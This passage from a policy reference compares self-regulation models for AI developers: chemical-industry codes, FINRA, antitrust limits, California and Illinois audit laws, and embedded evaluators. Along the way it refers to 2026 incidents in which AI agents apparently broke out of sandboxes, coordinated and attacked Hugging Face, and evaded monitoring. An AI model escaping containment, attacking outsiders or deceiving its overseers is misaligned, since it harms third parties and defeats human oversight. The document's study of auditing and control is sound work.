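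Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared the factories of members and non-members between 1987 and 1996, using the federal Toxics Release Inventory, in which factories report how much of each toxic chemical they release. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same part of the industry, so that a company could not look cleaner merely because it had shrunk or had always made less harmful products.

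Members improved no faster than non-members, and the evidence suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. Companies in the dirtier parts of the industry were also more likely to join, so joining was a poor sign of good conduct.

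The study relied on emissions that factories reported themselves, and companies that chose to join may have differed from those that stayed out in ways the data do not capture. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran later tried to correct for this self-selection, using data from 1988 to 2001. They found in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) that members' plants polluted about 16% more than comparable plants outside the programme, but in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by about two thirds.

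The two results are consistent because an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while much of the harm from ordinary pollution falls on the neighbours. A code without penalties seems to help companies do what they already have reason to do. By this reasoning, a similar code for AI might improve the protection of model weights, since theft hurts the developer. It would do less to stop AI agents from attacking strangers, unless the victims could make the developer pay.

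Responsible Care also shows why a body like INPO should not be judged by its membership rules alone. Both sets of rules were compulsory for members, but INPO also had inspectors, an insurer that cared about their ratings, and a regulator that could close a plant. The chemical association had none of these for its code and made outside certification compulsory only later.

### A self-regulatory body under a public agency

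Some commentators want an AI version of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organisation that its members fund, but a 1938 law put bodies of this kind under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. A brokerage that deals with the public generally has to join. FINRA drafts rules, the SEC publishes them for comment and must approve most of them, and FINRA's examiners check that members comply. FINRA can fine a firm, suspend it or bar a person from the industry. A member can appeal to the SEC and then to a court.

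FINRA publishes its disciplinary decisions, and anyone can look up a broker's record for free. This openness is a major advantage over INPO, and over the binding corporate rules, whose register does not record violations. An AI body that worked like FINRA could publish each developer's failed inspections.

A regulator that depends on an industry's money can still become lenient toward it. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted prices for many large companies' shares in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The dealers' own association, FINRA's predecessor, was supposed to police them, but in 1996 the SEC censured it for failing to do so and found that the dealers had too much influence over it. The association then separated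 its regulatory arm from the market it ran and added more outsiders to its boards.

Two academics using public price data had found what the association had missed, much as Cranor's team found illegal answers in banks' notices that regulators had not noticed. The SEC could then force the association to reform. The case supports the design to that extent, since the censure depended on an agency with power over the association.

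Industry capture would probably be worse in AI than in securities. There are thousands of American securities firms, whereas a handful of developers would supply nearly all of an AI body's money and most of its experts. The largest could also favour rules that they already meet and smaller competitors cannot afford. A public majority on the board and fees based on revenue would not help much if only the companies' staff understood the tests.

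The more basic obstacle is that Congress has not given any federal agency the power to approve or overturn safety rules for AI developers. A self-regulatory body without an agency overseeing it would resemble the chemical association more than FINRA.

### What competition law allows

A joint safety code is an agreement between competitors, so it is subject to American antitrust law, which forbids such agreements if they unreasonably restrain trade. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he conceded that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

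Limits on progress in such a code raise a legitimate antitrust concern. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that engineers who competed on price would design unsafe structures. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous, and said in effect that the society should take that argument to Congress. Developers who agreed to delay their next models would be making a similar argument.

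An agreement to test every sandbox before use carries much less legal risk, because it does not reduce what the companies sell. Standards bodies have written similar safety rules for over a century, but they can be liable when a member uses the rules against a competitor. In a 1982 case, people connected with a leading maker of boiler safety devices had used their posts in an engineering society to suggest that a smaller competitor's device broke the society's boiler code, and the Supreme Court held the society liable. An AI standards body would need to keep a developer's staff away from decisions about that developer's competitors, which is harder when most of the experts work for one of the developers.

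Developers can reduce antitrust uncertainty by asking the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a planned agreement. Supervision by a public agency gives better protection. In 2007 the Supreme Court threw out an antitrust suit against investment banks partly because the SEC closely supervised the conduct at issue. A body supervised by an agency, as FINRA is by the SEC, could therefore probably go further than a private association without such supervision. Congress could also write an explicit exemption, ideally a narrow one that covers safety measures but not prices.

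### California's optional verifiers

In 2019 Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a market in regulation. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, license private regulators, and require each AI company to buy the services of one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that let its clients miss the targets.

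California's SB 813, which became law in September 2026, keeps the private verifiers but drops the obligation to use one. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses, in *SB 813* (2026), names the organisation Fathom as the bill's source. Early drafts gave companies a strong reason to take part. According to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a certificate would at first have given developers an affirmative defence if their model injured someone. A later draft made the certificate a presumption of reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. Both drafts resembled Washington state's rule for payment cards, under which a certificate protects a company even if its security has since lapsed.

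The enacted text contains neither. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending or terminating a designation. The criteria cover expertise, independence and conflicts of interest. A verifier may accept a market fee from the company it assesses, but the fee must not depend on the result. The agency must convene working groups, including safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to prepare the criteria.

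The law does not require any developer to hire a verifier. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under one of its standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This resembles the FTC's view of payment card certificates and the tugboat decision. A developer that passed an audit would have evidence of care, but the injured person could still argue that the audit had missed something important.

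The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the result a "voluntary flexible framework". It neither requires developers to take part nor shields them from lawsuits, so their main incentives to join are the value of an audit in court and the demands of customers and insurers. Those may be enough for a company that expects to be sued, but a developer with poor controls has good reason to stay out.

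A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors themselves. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, an unregistered person may not offer, sell or conduct an audit of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

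The independence rules became weaker during drafting. An earlier draft barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final version, as the summary describes it, bars an auditor from seeking or accepting such a job while taking part in the audit, so someone could apparently join the client as soon as the report was finished. Registered auditors must also avoid relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, which may cover the worst cases.

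### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois adopted the requirement that California left out when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Act applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Like the Californian and New York laws, it requires them to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees the three laws as an emerging de facto national standard for transparency.

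From 1 January 2028 each of these developers also has to hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out the terms in some detail:

- The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes.
- Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result.
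- The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. This is partly right, since SB 315's assessment of internal controls could reveal, for example, that a monitoring system was never switched on. But developers set their own thresholds, as they do under California's SB 53, so a developer with a modest framework can pass an honest audit.

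The developer also controls what outsiders read. It makes the redactions, for reasons that include trade secrets and cybersecurity, and must explain them only as far as those concerns allow. The copy it sends to the state is redacted too. The developer may also restrict the auditor's notes and require the auditor to read sensitive files on its premises. Some of these limits are necessary, since a detailed account of a weak sandbox would help an attacker. The Attorney General would still learn more from an unredacted copy, and if the state obtains one, the Act already exempts it from public records requests.

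Under the Act, Illinois will probably not hear about most breaches like those of 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but the definition is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring can count only if the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Google could plausibly have decided that Gemini's three break-ins did not qualify.

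There are probably too few people who can do these audits. An auditor needs experienced people who understand the safety of frontier models, and most of them work or have worked for the developers, or own shares in those companies. The Act bans financial interests for the auditing organisation but calls only for disclosure of individual staff members' conflicts in the report, so a team member with shares in the client might be allowed to take part. The Hugging Face investigators relied on one of the models involved in the attack, which suggests that experts are scarce.

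Large accounting firms could fill some of the gap. They know how to test internal controls, and California's AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from some of its requirements because their profession already regulates them. An accountant can check whether a company followed its procedure for approving a test, but judging whether the sandbox would contain a model trying to escape takes different skills. Firms have almost 18 months between the signing of the Illinois Act and the start of its audit duty to train people, but they have little reason to invest until they know how many clients there will be.

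### Evaluators inside the company

An annual audit, like an annual payment card assessment, provides little information about the months between audits. OpenAI's agents began to exchange messages in May and attacked Hugging Face in July, so an auditor who had finished in April would have missed both.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised that independent evaluators would work inside Anthropic permanently, with the same access as its own risk-assessment teams (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). They will have the right to publish their findings without the company's editorial control. Anthropic made the commitment unilaterally and with immediate effect, and Amodei wants every frontier developer to do the same. He expects the evaluators to check safety practices, report incidents, and examine how the company trains its models as well as the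 finished products.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company would also adopt evaluators with employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Outlook India's later article, *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, points out that neither his reply nor Elon Musk's "Dario is right" endorsed the whole plan.

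Of the five designs, this one would best reveal what companies do. An evaluator with a staff account could have read the alert of 27 June and asked why the run was still going. Waldman learned about privacy practice from engineers, and embedded evaluators would meet a company's engineers every day. The right to publish removes the restriction that weakened the Hugging Face investigation, whose report OpenAI could redact.

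The weakness is that the company grants the access and can end it, just as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, on the difficulty of unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A company under the same pressure could limit what evaluators see, for example by no longer inviting them to certain meetings, which would be much less obvious than expelling them.

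Evaluators may also come to share the outlook of the people around them. To guard against this, the NRC moves the resident inspectors it keeps at every nuclear plant after seven years at most. The NRC can also close a plant, whereas an embedded evaluator can only publish, and she might hesitate to do so over a problem that the company says it is about to fix.

Anthropic has also asked for a law. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes requiring developers to publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. A federal statute of this kind would bind competitors, which answers Kaplan's objection. It might also displace state rules on the subjects it covered, so a weak statute could leave the public with less protection than Illinois law already provides.

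### One obligation in four forms

The following comparison is this reference's own illustration, and nobody has proposed the text. Suppose that developers accept one rule about testing agents:

*Before an agent runs with its safeguards off, someone outside the test team tries to reach the internet from the sandbox and records that the attempt failed. Someone monitors the run, and stops it if nobody can explain a severe alert within 30 minutes.*

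The rule would have addressed the main faults of 2026, when Irregular's clients did not check the connection and OpenAI let a run continue after an alert. Its value depends on which document contains it.

| Form | Who checks | What the company or checker publishes | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Nobody, unless the company admits evaluators | The promise | Embarrassment, and possibly an FTC case if the company misled customers |
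| Clause in a company's safety framework | The company, and from 2028 an auditor under the Illinois Act | The framework and a redacted audit report | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $1 million, then $3 million, in Illinois |
| Company rules that bind like BCRs | The company's own auditors, and a regulator on request | The rules and the name of the liable company | Compensation to victims, plus any regulatory penalty |
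| Audited sector code | The code body's inspectors, using one procedure for everyone | Results for each company | Fines or suspension, and perhaps dearer insurance or lost customers |

As a pledge, the rule would probably become only a promise to "isolate agents during hazardous tests", which six chief executives could sign in a week. Google kept its breaches from the public for almost two months, and a pledge would not have made it disclose them sooner.

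Putting the rule in a safety framework gives it legal force, but the developer can still rewrite it. A developer could also argue that the state laws do not cover the rule, because they concern catastrophic risk and an open internet connection rarely threatens 50 lives. The Illinois Act makes this argument harder by requiring frameworks to address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. An Illinois auditor could ask for the record of each connection test and compare these records with the list of runs.

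Rules that bind like BCRs would help the victim most. A company in Hugging Face's position could sue a named member of the group, and if the rules copied the GDPR's burden of proof, the developer would have to show that it was not responsible. BCRs cover companies in the group but not outside contractors such as Irregular, so the rules would also have to make the developer answerable for tests that it pays others to run. The public would see the rules, but audit results would go to the board, so people outside the company would seldom learn how often it followed them.

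Under an audited sector code, an inspector would try the connection herself, using the same method at every developer. The body running the code could also certify testing contractors. One inspection of the contractor Irregular before April would have protected several developers' tests. Outsiders could compare developers if they knew both how many checks each company had failed and how many tests the body had inspected, so it would need to publish both numbers. Inspections would need to be unannounced, or the code would have the same problem between visits as the payment card standard.

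This form depends most on people who are still in short supply and on a body willing to punish its biggest members, which the chemical association was not. A code could borrow the liability clause from binding corporate rules (BCRs), so that victims could take legal action even if the body did nothing.

A developer that stayed outside the code could still run an agent in a badly isolated sandbox, from which it could attack anyone on the internet. Insurers dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power, where plants can hardly operate without insurance. AI developers depend in the same way on cloud companies for computing power and on large customers for revenue, and either could require membership of the code in their contracts. Chinese developers and companies that own their data centres would be harder to reach this way, but any that sell general-purpose models in Europe must still obey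 the AI Act.
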